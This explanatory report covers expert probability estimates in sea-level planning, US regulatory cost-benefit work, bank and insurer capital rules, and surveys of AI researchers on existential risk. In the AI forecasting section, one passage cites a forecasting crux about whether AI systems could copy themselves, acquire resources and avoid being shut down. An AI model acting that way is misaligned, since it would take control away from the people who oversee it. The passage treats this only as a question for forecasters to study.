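Ice sheets are the most uncertain part of sea-level forecasts. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of two-day workshops that 22 specialists attended in Washington and near London in 2018. The experts estimated snowfall, meltwater and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, assuming warming of either 2°C or 5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. They discussed the questions together but answered privately.

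The analysts applied Cooke's weighting and kept only experts with a calibration score above 0.01. Eight qualified, six from the Washington workshop and two from the London one. Although the questions were carefully written, the analysts also had to discard answers from two specialists, one who had understood the physical processes differently from how the questionnaire described them and one who had misread the baseline.

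The chance of an extreme total from three ice sheets depends on how likely they are to reach extremes together. In the 5°C case, the 95th percentiles for 2100 are 99 cm for Greenland, 93 cm for West Antarctica and 46 cm for East Antarctica, or 238 cm in all. The total would have a 5% chance of exceeding 238 cm only if all three ice sheets always reached their extremes together. If they were independent, all three would exceed their 95th percentiles about once in 8,000 times. The analysts therefore asked each expert how likely one process was to exceed its 95th percentile if another had done so. Using those answers, they estimated the 95th percentile of the total at 178 cm. The estimates were roughly 15% higher than if the processes had been treated as independent.

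| Sea-level rise from 2000 to 2100 | Median | 5th–95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets only, 2°C | 26 cm | 3–81 cm |
| Ice sheets only, 5°C | 51 cm | 7–178 cm |
| All causes, 2°C | 69 cm | 36–126 cm |
| All causes, 5°C | 111 cm | 62–238 cm |

For a high-emissions future, the IPCC's fifth assessment had given only a likely range for the ice sheets, from 6 to 35 cm. The top of the experts' likely range, adjusted to similar conditions, was almost three times as high. Bamber and colleagues object to publishing likely ranges alone, because this can hide much higher possible outcomes from planners. In their 5°C case for 2200, the likely range ends at the 83rd percentile, which is 2.5 metres, but the 95th percentile is 7.5 metres.

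The experts were also less certain than a comparable panel had been six years earlier, because research in between had suggested new ways for ice to collapse. Bamber and colleagues call this increase in uncertainty "negative learning". It means that waiting for better science may not settle a threshold.

Other researchers doubt that such probabilities deserve much weight. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites evidence that experts tend to be overconfident. It also cites an argument by Gonéri Le Cozannet and colleagues that the same expert knowledge fits too many different distributions. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* illustrates this by fitting a model to one set of expert assessments, read in turn as flat, beta and bell-shaped distributions. The choice of distribution mattered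 considerably in the tails. Cooke's test questions also cannot show whether 178 cm is the right 95th percentile for a world 5°C warmer.

### California's 1-in-200 sea level

California has gone further than most governments in using experts' probability estimates about ice sheets in its planning. In 2014 Robert Kopp and colleagues published sea-level projections for tide gauges around the world. They took the middle of their ice-sheet distributions from the IPCC's fifth assessment and the shape of the tails from an earlier expert elicitation by Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall. The state's scientific advisers used these projections, and guidance from the California Ocean Protection Council (2018) built on them. The California Coastal Commission's *Science updates to the CCC SLR Policy Guidance* (2018) sets out three planning levels. The heights below are for San Francisco in 2100 under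 high emissions.

| Planning level | Chance that the sea rises higher | Intended for | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk aversion | 17% | Projects that can adapt or would do little harm if flooded | 3.4 feet |
| Medium-high risk aversion | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 | Projects with greater consequences, such as housing | 6.9 feet |
| Extreme risk aversion (H++) | None given | Projects that cannot adapt and might be lost for good | 10.2 feet |

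The 1-in-200 height is a surrogate threshold, like the NRC's pipe size. But the probability behind it covers the whole period up to 2100 and assumes a particular emissions path. Calculating an overall probability would also require an estimate of how likely that path is, which the guidance doesn't include.

The Council added the extreme scenario because the probabilities it was using might understate the risk of losing the West Antarctic ice sheet. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms in a Simple Antarctic Ice Sheet* gives Kopp's 90% interval for Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 as −11 to 33 cm. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard had published a model in which ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, and its average contribution was 64 or 105 cm, depending on how they calibrated it. If that model was even roughly right, the older distribution gave far too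 little probability to large ice losses.

People asked the Coastal Commission, which rules on coastal development, why they should plan for a sea level rise with a 0.5% chance. Batha (2019), in *Rationale for using the “medium-high risk aversion” sea level rise scenario*, answered that houses are hard to move and that underestimating the rise would be costly. She added that studying this level did not oblige anyone to build for it, since an owner could design for a lower rise and agree in advance to remove the building if the water came too close. She also argued that the true chance was probably above 0.5%, because the calculation had left out the new ice research.

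That last argument supports the height but not the probability attached to it. If the real chance were 5%, Californians would have been planning for a sea level with a 1-in-20 chance while believing the chance was 1 in 200. The number mostly determined what applicants had to analyse, so the error would have been tolerable for much the same reason as at Yucca Mountain. It would have been more serious if the state had used 1 in 200 as a guarantee of safety.

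### Keeping the scenarios and dropping the probability

The IPCC dealt with the same problem in its sixth assessment by separating the ice processes that scientists understood from those they didn't. According to the California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024), five sets of projections included only processes in which scientists had at least medium confidence. Two more, for low and high emissions, added processes in which they had low confidence, such as the early break-up of Antarctic ice shelves, collapsing ice cliffs and faster melting in Greenland. The IPCC treated the likelihood of those two sets as unknown.

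Bamber and colleagues' elicitation was one of the main sources for the low-confidence sets. The IPCC therefore used the experts' distributions to work out how high the sea might rise, but did not endorse their probabilities. It warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. This compromise is defensible because it let the IPCC warn of the danger without claiming to know how likely it is, but planners still have to decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

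California followed the IPCC in 2024. Its new guidance has five scenarios, each defined by the global average sea level rise by 2100. The other columns give the statewide rise in feet.

| Scenario | Global rise by 2100 | California, 2050 | California, 2100 | California, 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 m | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Intermediate-Low | 0.5 m | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Intermediate | 1.0 m | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
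| Intermediate-High | 1.5 m | 1.0 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| High | 2.0 m | 1.2 | 6.6 | 11.9 |

To build the scenarios, scientists took thousands of simulated sea-level paths for each emissions future. For the Intermediate scenario, they kept every path from any emissions future that reached 1 metre in 2100, give or take 2 cm. Counting these paths would not give the scenario's probability, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the emissions futures. A planner who assumes a certain amount of warming can still get a probability for the scenario under that assumption.

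The Council dropped the extreme H++ scenario because it no longer considers it physically plausible. H++ needed very fast sea-level rise in the next few decades, and scientists now think the ice processes behind it could matter only towards the end of the century or later. The Council still recommends that planners evaluate the new High scenario, along with the Intermediate and Intermediate-High ones, although it says that no statement about the High scenario's likelihood is possible.

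For 2100, the old 1-in-200 heights are close to the new Intermediate-High and High scenarios, so the description changed more than the heights did. For 2050, the old heights were substantially greater than the new ones. The guidance still includes judgements of likelihood, but in words. For example, it describes 0.8 feet as the "most likely" rise by 2050, and defines "most likely" by agreement among several lines of evidence, without a percentage.

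Dropping the 1 in 200 figure better reflected what is known about the ice, but it made the guidance harder to challenge. Critics could attack the old figure, and Batha could explain whether it was probably too high or too low. It is much harder to show that the "High" scenario is too high. Local planners also now have less help from the state in deciding how cautious to be. According to the California Ocean Protection Council's *Frequently Asked Questions State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024), the guidance is not a regulatory document, so it has force only where agencies such as the Coastal Commission apply it.

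### Counting the benefits of US rules

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used expert probability estimates to assess the benefits of its rules. Prevented deaths account for most of the estimated benefit of many air-pollution rules, and most of those deaths are attributed to fine particles. In an elicitation the EPA completed in 2006, twelve specialists each gave a probability distribution for how much a slight drop in the average concentration of these particles would reduce adult mortality. Their central estimates tended to be higher than the EPA's existing estimate, and their ranges were wider.

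The agency reported a separate benefit estimate for each expert rather than pooling them. The estimated benefits of the stricter daily limit it adopted that year ranged from about $9 billion to about $75 billion a year, against costs of about $5 billion. The benefits exceeded the costs under every expert's estimate, even though the highest estimate was about eight times the lowest.

The elicitation could not have set the limit, because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base these limits on health, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not weigh costs when it sets them. The experts' numbers therefore belonged in the cost-benefit analysis published with the rule. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles in its analyses, saying its earlier figures had conveyed false precision. But leaving a benefit out of a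 total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is also a precise figure.

Expert probabilities have had a less visible part in the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage in dollars from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Official US estimates came from economic models, but some of the models' inputs were expert guesses. Kriegler and colleagues cite one model, by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, that gave a 1.2% chance of losing a quarter of world output at 2.5°C of warming and a 6.8% chance at 6°C. Nordhaus had derived those probabilities from a survey of nineteen experts in the early 1990s. They add

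$$0.012\times 25\%=0.3\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.068\times 25\%=1.7\%$$

of world output to the expected damage, and doubling the probabilities would double both figures. The tipping-point panel's much higher numbers can't simply replace them, because triggering a tipping point need not cost a quarter of world output. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, note that economists often leave such effects out altogether because they are so uncertain.

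The economist Robert Pindyck went further and proposed replacing the models with a survey. In work published in 2019, he asked economists and climate scientists how likely various losses of output were, including losses of 20% or more, and how far emissions would have to fall to avoid the worst losses. The answers implied an average carbon cost of more than $200 a tonne. When he removed outliers and kept only respondents who were confident in their answers, the average fell to between $80 and $100. A few extreme answers had raised it, as one expert's had raised Livermore's earthquake hazard estimates.

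In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the official figure, withdrew the group's estimates and told the EPA to consider removing the calculation from permits and rules. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse-gas damage unless a statute plainly required it, and then to do only what the statute required.

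## Why did bank regulators drop expert-based tail estimates, and what replaced them?

A bank's capital requirement has to be a single sum of money, whereas a coastal planner can prepare for several possible sea levels. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. For more than a decade, regulators let some banks calculate part of this requirement from their own experts' estimates of very rare losses, but in 2017 they decided to end the practice.

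The rules came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards that governments turn into law. Its second set of standards, Basel II, required banks to hold capital against operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, system failures, lawsuits and similar events rather than from bad loans or falling markets. Under the simplest method, a bank held 15% of its average gross income. Under the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA), a bank could use its own model if its supervisor approved, and the largest US banks had to do so. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* sets the standard at the 99.9th percentile over one year, so a bank's operational losses should exceed this capital in only one year in 1,000.

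### From a scenario to a capital figure

Suppose a bank's experts judge that a €1 billion fraud would happen once in 500 years, a 0.2% chance each year. The standard allows only a 0.1% yearly chance that losses exceed the bank's capital, so the bank must hold at least €1 billion. If the experts say once in 2,000 years instead, the chance is 0.05%, and if there are no other large losses to consider, the fraud doesn't affect how much capital the bank needs. This would be true even if the fraud cost €10 billion, because the standard limits how often losses exceed the capital and not by how much.

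Real banks face many scenarios, and their probabilities add up. If a bank faces ten unrelated frauds of €1 billion, each expected once in 2,000 years, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 0.5%. Together they require at least €1 billion of capital, though none of them would alone.

Most AMA banks combined everything in a model with two parts, one for how many losses occur in a year (frequency) and one for how large each loss is (severity). A computer draws a number of losses for one imaginary year, draws a size for each and adds them up. After many thousands of such years, the capital figure is the total that only 0.1% of them exceed. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, give a shortcut that works when a few huge losses dominate:

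$$\text{capital}\approx F^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{0.001}{\lambda}\right)+\text{average yearly loss}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average number of losses a year, and $F^{-1}(q)$ is the loss size that a fraction $q$ of losses fall below. At ten losses a year, a thousand years contain 10,000 losses, so the bank needs to know the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. The rules required at least five years of records, which would contain fifty losses at that rate.

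The capital figure depends heavily on the probability of losses larger than any in the bank's records. Peters and colleagues simulated a medium-sized bank with 990 small losses a year and ten potentially large ones, which they drew from a lognormal distribution. When they raised the distribution's spread, $\sigma$, from 2.5 to 2.8, the average yearly loss rose by a third, from €136 million to €181 million, but the capital figure tripled, from €1.8 billion to €5.5 billion. Five years of data would include only fifty of the potentially large losses, and an estimate of $\sigma$ from fifty losses has a standard error of about 0.25, which is too large to distinguish the two cases.

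Experts were supposed to fill this gap. Under the Basel rules, their scenarios could play the larger part wherever a bank had few losses and a heavy tail. Managers and risk specialists typically met in workshops to judge how often each kind of disaster would happen and what it would cost. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) reports that the typical bank used 115 scenarios, and that many banks had about twenty times as many scenarios above €10 million as actual losses of that size.

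At the typical bank, the scenarios implied a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and above €194 million once in 1,000 years, so a loss ten times rarer was only about 2.2 times as large. In the simulated bank of Peters and colleagues, with the lower value of $\sigma$, it would be nearly five times as large. The comparison is loose, because it sets medians across real banks against a single invented one. But it fits the known tendency of people who start from a familiar figure to adjust it too little, and so understate extremes such as the 99.9th percentile. In the experts' favour, the scenarios at AMA banks implied roughly the same frequency of large losses as the banks' own records, although that check can't cover the 1-in-1,000-year loss that sets the capital.

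### The bank pays for its own pessimism

Shareholders' money usually costs a bank more than borrowed money. If the difference is five percentage points a year, changing the estimate for the €1 billion fraud from once in 500 years to once in 2,000 could save the bank up to €50 million a year. The bank's loss record would hardly ever show that the new estimate was wrong, because the chance of seeing no such fraud in ten years is 98% if the first estimate is right and 99.5% if the second is.

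The rules also gave this incentive to the people in the workshops. A bank had to be able to divide its operational-risk capital among its business lines so as to reward managers for controlling risk better. A manager could earn that reward by improving the controls or by persuading colleagues that a disaster was rarer than they thought.

An honest expert who finds both 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000 defensible may settle on the figure that costs the bank less without noticing why. This is called motivational bias. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* reports that only 14 of 42 AMA banks explicitly addressed it when they built their scenarios.

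US regulators saw the problem too. In their *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS told banks to have independent staff challenge the estimates. They also doubted that a bank could credibly combine hypothetical losses with real ones in a single model, and suggested running the scenarios in a separate model as a benchmark for the main one. This advice is sensible, but the staff who challenge the estimates still work for the bank. Reactor operators also had money at stake in the pipe-break estimates, but the NRC ran that elicitation. AI companies that assess the dangers of their own models are closer to the banks' position.

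The 2008 data are consistent with low estimates but don't prove them. Capital for operational risk was 10.8% of gross income at the typical AMA bank and 12.8% at the typical bank using other methods, although AMA banks had more large losses even after allowing for their size. AMA banks held €16.9 million in capital for each yearly loss of €100,000 or more, while the others held €28.9 million. The Basel Committee pointed out that AMA banks were generally larger and more complex and had better records of their losses; it did not attribute the gap to incentives. Outside the United States, most banks could also choose their method, and a bank whose model gave a high figure had little reason to apply for approval.

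### Why the Committee gave up

In 2011, the Basel Committee's guidelines *Operational Risk* still expected banks' methods to converge as the field matured. But in 2016, its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed removing the advanced measurement approach (AMA) because it was inherently complex and banks modelled their risks in so many ways that nobody could compare the results. This had damaged confidence in reported capital ratios generally. Bill Coen, the Committee's secretary general, said that views on the AMA were largely in agreement, according to the Risk.net article *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*.

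The final decision came in December 2017 as part of the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), a larger package that aimed to reduce excessive variation in how banks measured their risks. Many people had lost faith in those measurements at the height of the financial crisis. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that American members of the Committee also wanted to limit internal models so that banks would be easier to compare.

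The Committee did not mention self-serving estimates when it announced its 2016 proposal. But when two similar banks report very different capital needs, a supervisor can't easily tell whether the lower figure comes from better controls, a different choice of curve or wishful scenarios.

The earthquake studies by Livermore and EPRI had also produced incompatible answers, and the nuclear authorities responded by writing a better procedure, the SSHAC process. That was practical for a few large studies that each served many plants for years. Bank supervisors faced dozens of banks, each with about a hundred scenarios that needed regular updating. Using anything like the SSHAC process for all of them would have cost far more than using a formula.

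### A formula without experts

The Financial Stability Institute's summary *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019) explains that the new method replaced every Basel II approach to operational risk. The method starts from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size calculated from its published accounts. The baseline is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €10 billion, the baseline is €1.47 billion.

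The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* then scales the baseline by an internal loss multiplier, which for all but the smallest banks is

$$\ln\left(e-1+\left(\frac{15\times\text{average yearly loss}}{\text{baseline}}\right)^{0.8}\right).$$

The average covers the past ten years. If the example bank lost €98 million a year, the fraction equals 1, the multiplier is 1 and the bank holds €1.47 billion. Doubling the losses would raise the multiplier to 1.24. A single €1 billion fraud would add €100 million to the ten-year average and about €360 million to the required capital, but only after it had happened. Expert opinion about the fraud beforehand does not affect the requirement.

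Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, who worked on these models, objected strongly to the 2016 version. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), they complained that the formula was no longer tied to any stated probability. In their simulations, the capital it required could be as low as a bank's 1-in-100-year loss or higher than its 1-in-a-million-year loss. For two banks of similar size, one with the mildest loss profile and one with the worst, required capital would differ by at most 50% under the formula, but by a factor of more than thirty under the old kind of model.

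Peters and colleagues also found the formula unstable. In their simulations, a large bank's requirement could more than double from one year to the next even though its underlying risks had not changed. They expected banks to underreport losses, since each reported loss would raise the requirement, and to fall behind on new threats because scenarios no longer counted toward it.

The complaint about probability is correct. Requiring capital equal to 15% of a business indicator sets a surrogate threshold that has lost its link to a risk threshold, and nobody can say how often a bank that meets it will run out of capital. The comparisons with internal models are less convincing. Mignola and colleagues, who worked at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, generated losses from a lognormal distribution and then fitted the same type of distribution to them, but a real bank doesn't know which distribution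 its losses follow. The simulation also left out real modellers' stake in the result, so it missed much of what had gone wrong.

The 2016 version of the formula gave extra weight to losses above €10 million and €100 million, but the Committee dropped this weighting before adopting the formula. National authorities may set the multiplier to 1 for every bank. That stops the jumps and removes any reason to hide losses, but the requirement then reflects neither a bank's loss record nor its experts' estimates.

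Adoption is uneven. The European Union has applied the new method since January 2025, and the United Kingdom plans to start in January 2027, both with the multiplier fixed at 1. US regulators proposed their own version in 2023, but went back to revise the wider package after banks strongly opposed it. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III fragmented implementation of the revised capital framework* finds that the final Basel rules differ enough between countries that international banks have to comply with several versions at once.

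### Stress tests: a scenario without a probability

For losses on loans and investments, supervisors turned to stress tests, which estimate future losses under a scenario the supervisor writes. In its yearly test, the US Federal Reserve describes a deep recession, typically with unemployment of about 10% and steep falls in house and share prices, and estimates what each large bank would lose. The more a bank's capital ratio falls in the test, the more capital it must hold afterwards.

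The Federal Reserve models the stress test's recession on severe past recessions, and nobody has to estimate how likely it is. Every bank in the test faces the same recession, so a bank can't lower its capital requirement by calling the scenario improbable. But supervisors still judge likelihood when they choose the scenario. A supervisor who chooses 10% unemployment over 15% has decided that 15% is too remote to require capital for, and that decision is hard to dispute without a stated probability.

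A supervisor can also test banks against the wrong shock. The main recession scenarios in the Federal Reserve's stress tests for 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors fled. The bank was not yet included in the tests, but passing them would have shown little about the danger it was in. Experts might have given rising rates some weight if they had been asked for the probabilities of several kinds of shock, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

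When the supervisor chooses the scenario, banks also have a reason to lobby over it. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on its scenarios before each test. This would make its choices easier to challenge, including for banks that would save money if the scenario's recession were milder.

### Why insurers still estimate a 1-in-200 loss

European insurance regulators kept the kind of standard that bank regulators gave up for operational risk. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of absorbing its losses over the next year, so losses should exceed its capital only once in 200 years. Most insurers use a standard formula designed to meet that target, but an insurer can build its own model if its supervisor approves.

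These models also need expert judgement, for example about how many kinds of loss would occur in the same year. The rules require people with relevant knowledge to make such assumptions and to tell users how reliable the assumptions are. Under European guidelines, insurers should also document important judgements, have senior staff approve them and test them against evidence where they can. If a supervisor concludes that a model understates an insurer's risk, it can require the insurer to hold extra capital.

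Insurers have the same incentive that banks had under the AMA, because a low estimate saves them money. The estimate itself is somewhat easier. By the $3/n$ rule, showing from records alone that a loss is rarer than once in 200 years takes about 600 loss-free years, compared with 3,000 years for a limit of once in 1,000. No insurer has 600 comparable years either, but storms and earthquakes leave records outside the company, and several insurers can use the same catastrophe model, so a supervisor can compare their assumptions about a hurricane much more easily than two banks' guesses about a rogue trader. For risks specific to one insurer, such as internal fraud or computer failures, Solvency II supervisors have the same difficulty that bank supervisors had, and good documentation shows only how the insurer reached a low number.

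### Asking for probabilities without setting a limit

The Bank of England collects probability judgements from the industry but attaches no requirements to them. In its twice-yearly Systemic Risk Survey, it asks executives at banks, insurers and investment firms how likely they think a high-impact event is in the UK financial system, both within a year and over the following two years. They answer on a scale from very low to very high and name the risks that worry them most.

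Survey answers don't affect how much capital a firm must hold, so respondents have less reason to distort them. The survey is therefore a reasonable way to see which worries are growing. It would be a poor basis for a limit because its ratings, unlike the IPCC's terms, aren't tied to percentages, and one executive's "high" may be another's "medium".

Central banks have avoided probabilities almost entirely in their work on climate change. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks can use to estimate their losses. In one, governments cut emissions early and steadily. In another, they delay and then act abruptly, and in another, they keep to current policies. The Network presents these as possible futures, not forecasts, and does not assign them probabilities.

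This argument predates the Network. In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider criticised the IPCC for publishing emissions scenarios without probabilities, because policymakers would then assign their own with less knowledge. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, which don't have probabilities the way physical processes do. The finance professor Riccardo Rebonato has since made Schneider's case on behalf of investors, who can't price an asset from a list of scenarios without probabilities.

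Suppose a bank expects its loans to lose €100 million if governments act early, €300 million if they act late and €500 million if they keep to current policies. The expected loss is €300 million if the bank weights the three scenarios equally, and €400 million if it weights them at 10%, 30% and 60%. A bank that chooses no weights still has to set an interest rate, and that rate will imply some weights.

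Grübler and Nakicenovic have a point about choices, especially when the people reading a forecast also make the policy. But a bank has little say in policy and can sensibly bet on what governments will do, so Schneider's case for probabilities seems right for a bank setting its own prices. Supervisors need probabilities less, as long as they use the scenarios only to find weak spots. The Bank of England did this in 2021, when it had the largest UK banks and insurers work through three thirty-year scenarios and said in advance that it would not use the results to set their capital requirements.

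## What probabilities have experts given for extreme harm from AI?

Researchers who study extreme harm from AI usually ask experts how likely a catastrophe is without specifying how it would happen, whereas central banks start with scenarios when they study climate risk. A few people have instead estimated the probability of each step that would lead to an AI catastrophe. Group medians for an existential catastrophe by 2100 range from about one in a thousand to one in five, depending largely on whom the researchers asked.

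### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. According to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The last round did not come out until September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 10% replied, according to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

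The team asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. The question has no end date, and the 10% covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but have lost control of their fate.

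The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents had given a probability of 10% or more. If two in a hundred had answered slightly lower, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean, which rose by about two percentage points, is probably a better measure of the change.

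Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 three versions of the question gave a median of 5% and a fourth gave 10%. The fourth asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. The general question includes that possibility, so its probability can't logically be lower. In the peer-reviewed account by Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

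The effect on dates was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. For all occupations becoming fully automatable, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so it is hard to see why the dates are 69 years apart. In the latest round the gap was still 56 years, and AI Impacts has no full explanation for it.

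Most of the invited researchers didn't reply, and the response rate has fallen in every round, from 21% in 2016 to 10% now. The share of the whole invited group at or above 10% could be anywhere from about 5%, if everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, to about 95%, if they would all have answered higher. The true share is surely nowhere near either extreme, and Korzekwa and the others found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But they compared people by known characteristics, and nobody knows how worried the people who didn't reply are.

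Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, audience members answered a nearly identical question, and their median answer fell in the 40–60% band. Selection explains only some of the difference, because they were not a panel of AI researchers and answered more than two years after the 2023 survey.

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys, because their employers now publish less. Some have given estimates elsewhere. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. Both gave these figures casually, not through an elicitation process, in interviews for the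 non-profit Palisade Research, which approached people through its own contacts and says its sample isn't representative.

A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

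The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is a researcher, tried a more demanding method. From June to October 2022, it brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and disease, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants forecast alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

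The AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Months of argument barely brought the groups closer. Participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Disagreement within the groups was even wider. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. With answers this spread out, a group's median doesn't represent a shared opinion.

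Recruitment probably explains some of the difference between the two groups. Many of the experts came from circles where existential risk is a central concern. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The tournament also produced evidence that wording can greatly change people's estimates. The institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. Wording presumably affects experts less, but anyone who thinks in whole percentages will find it hard to express a risk of one in a million.

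In a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from the two ends of the range. The concerned group, all domain experts, began with a median estimate of about 25% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, began with a median of about 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

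Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points between the groups by only about one point.

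Arithmetic explains much of this. If $C$ is the catastrophe and $E$ is some earlier warning event, a consistent forecaster's probabilities satisfy

$$P(C)=P(E)\,P(C\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(C\mid\text{not }E),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(C\mid E)\le\frac{P(C)}{P(E)}.$$

If a sceptic gives the catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the warning a 10% chance, their estimate of the catastrophe can't rise above 1.2% even after the warning comes true. For it to reach 20%, they would have to have given the warning no more than a 0.6% chance. So no event that the sceptics consider at all likely could bring them to the other group's view, unless they decided that their original probabilities were badly wrong.

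The groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the harm would come and how hard it would be to recover from.

### The 2026 Delphi study

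*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest recent figures for the near future. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming that organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities.

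An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. These thresholds differ greatly in severity. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts a million deaths at about $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage but killed fewer than 2,000 people.

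Suppose an expert thinks there is a 15% chance of a loss of $100 billion and a 0.5% chance of a million deaths. The expert's overall probability of catastrophe will be 15% or slightly more. That figure will hardly change if the expert then decides that a million deaths are a hundred times less likely, so readers can't work out the chance of mass death from it.

The answer format may also have pushed the figures up. Someone with no idea who spreads 100 points evenly over five levels puts 20 on catastrophe, close to the panel's highest average. The averages don't show how many people did something like this. A few very worried experts could have raised the averages too, as outliers did in the earthquake studies.

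The experts were also not a random sample. The team could track invitations to 826 people, 163 of whom completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Each person rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually worried, and that the team chose specialists in AI risk over people with a record of accurate forecasts.

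The 18 estimates also cover overlapping risks. An AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were separate and independent, 18 chances of 10% would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the estimates this way, and they did not ask the experts for a combined probability. They also say that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. But a regulator can't apply a limit on mass deaths to a number that may mostly describe financial losses.

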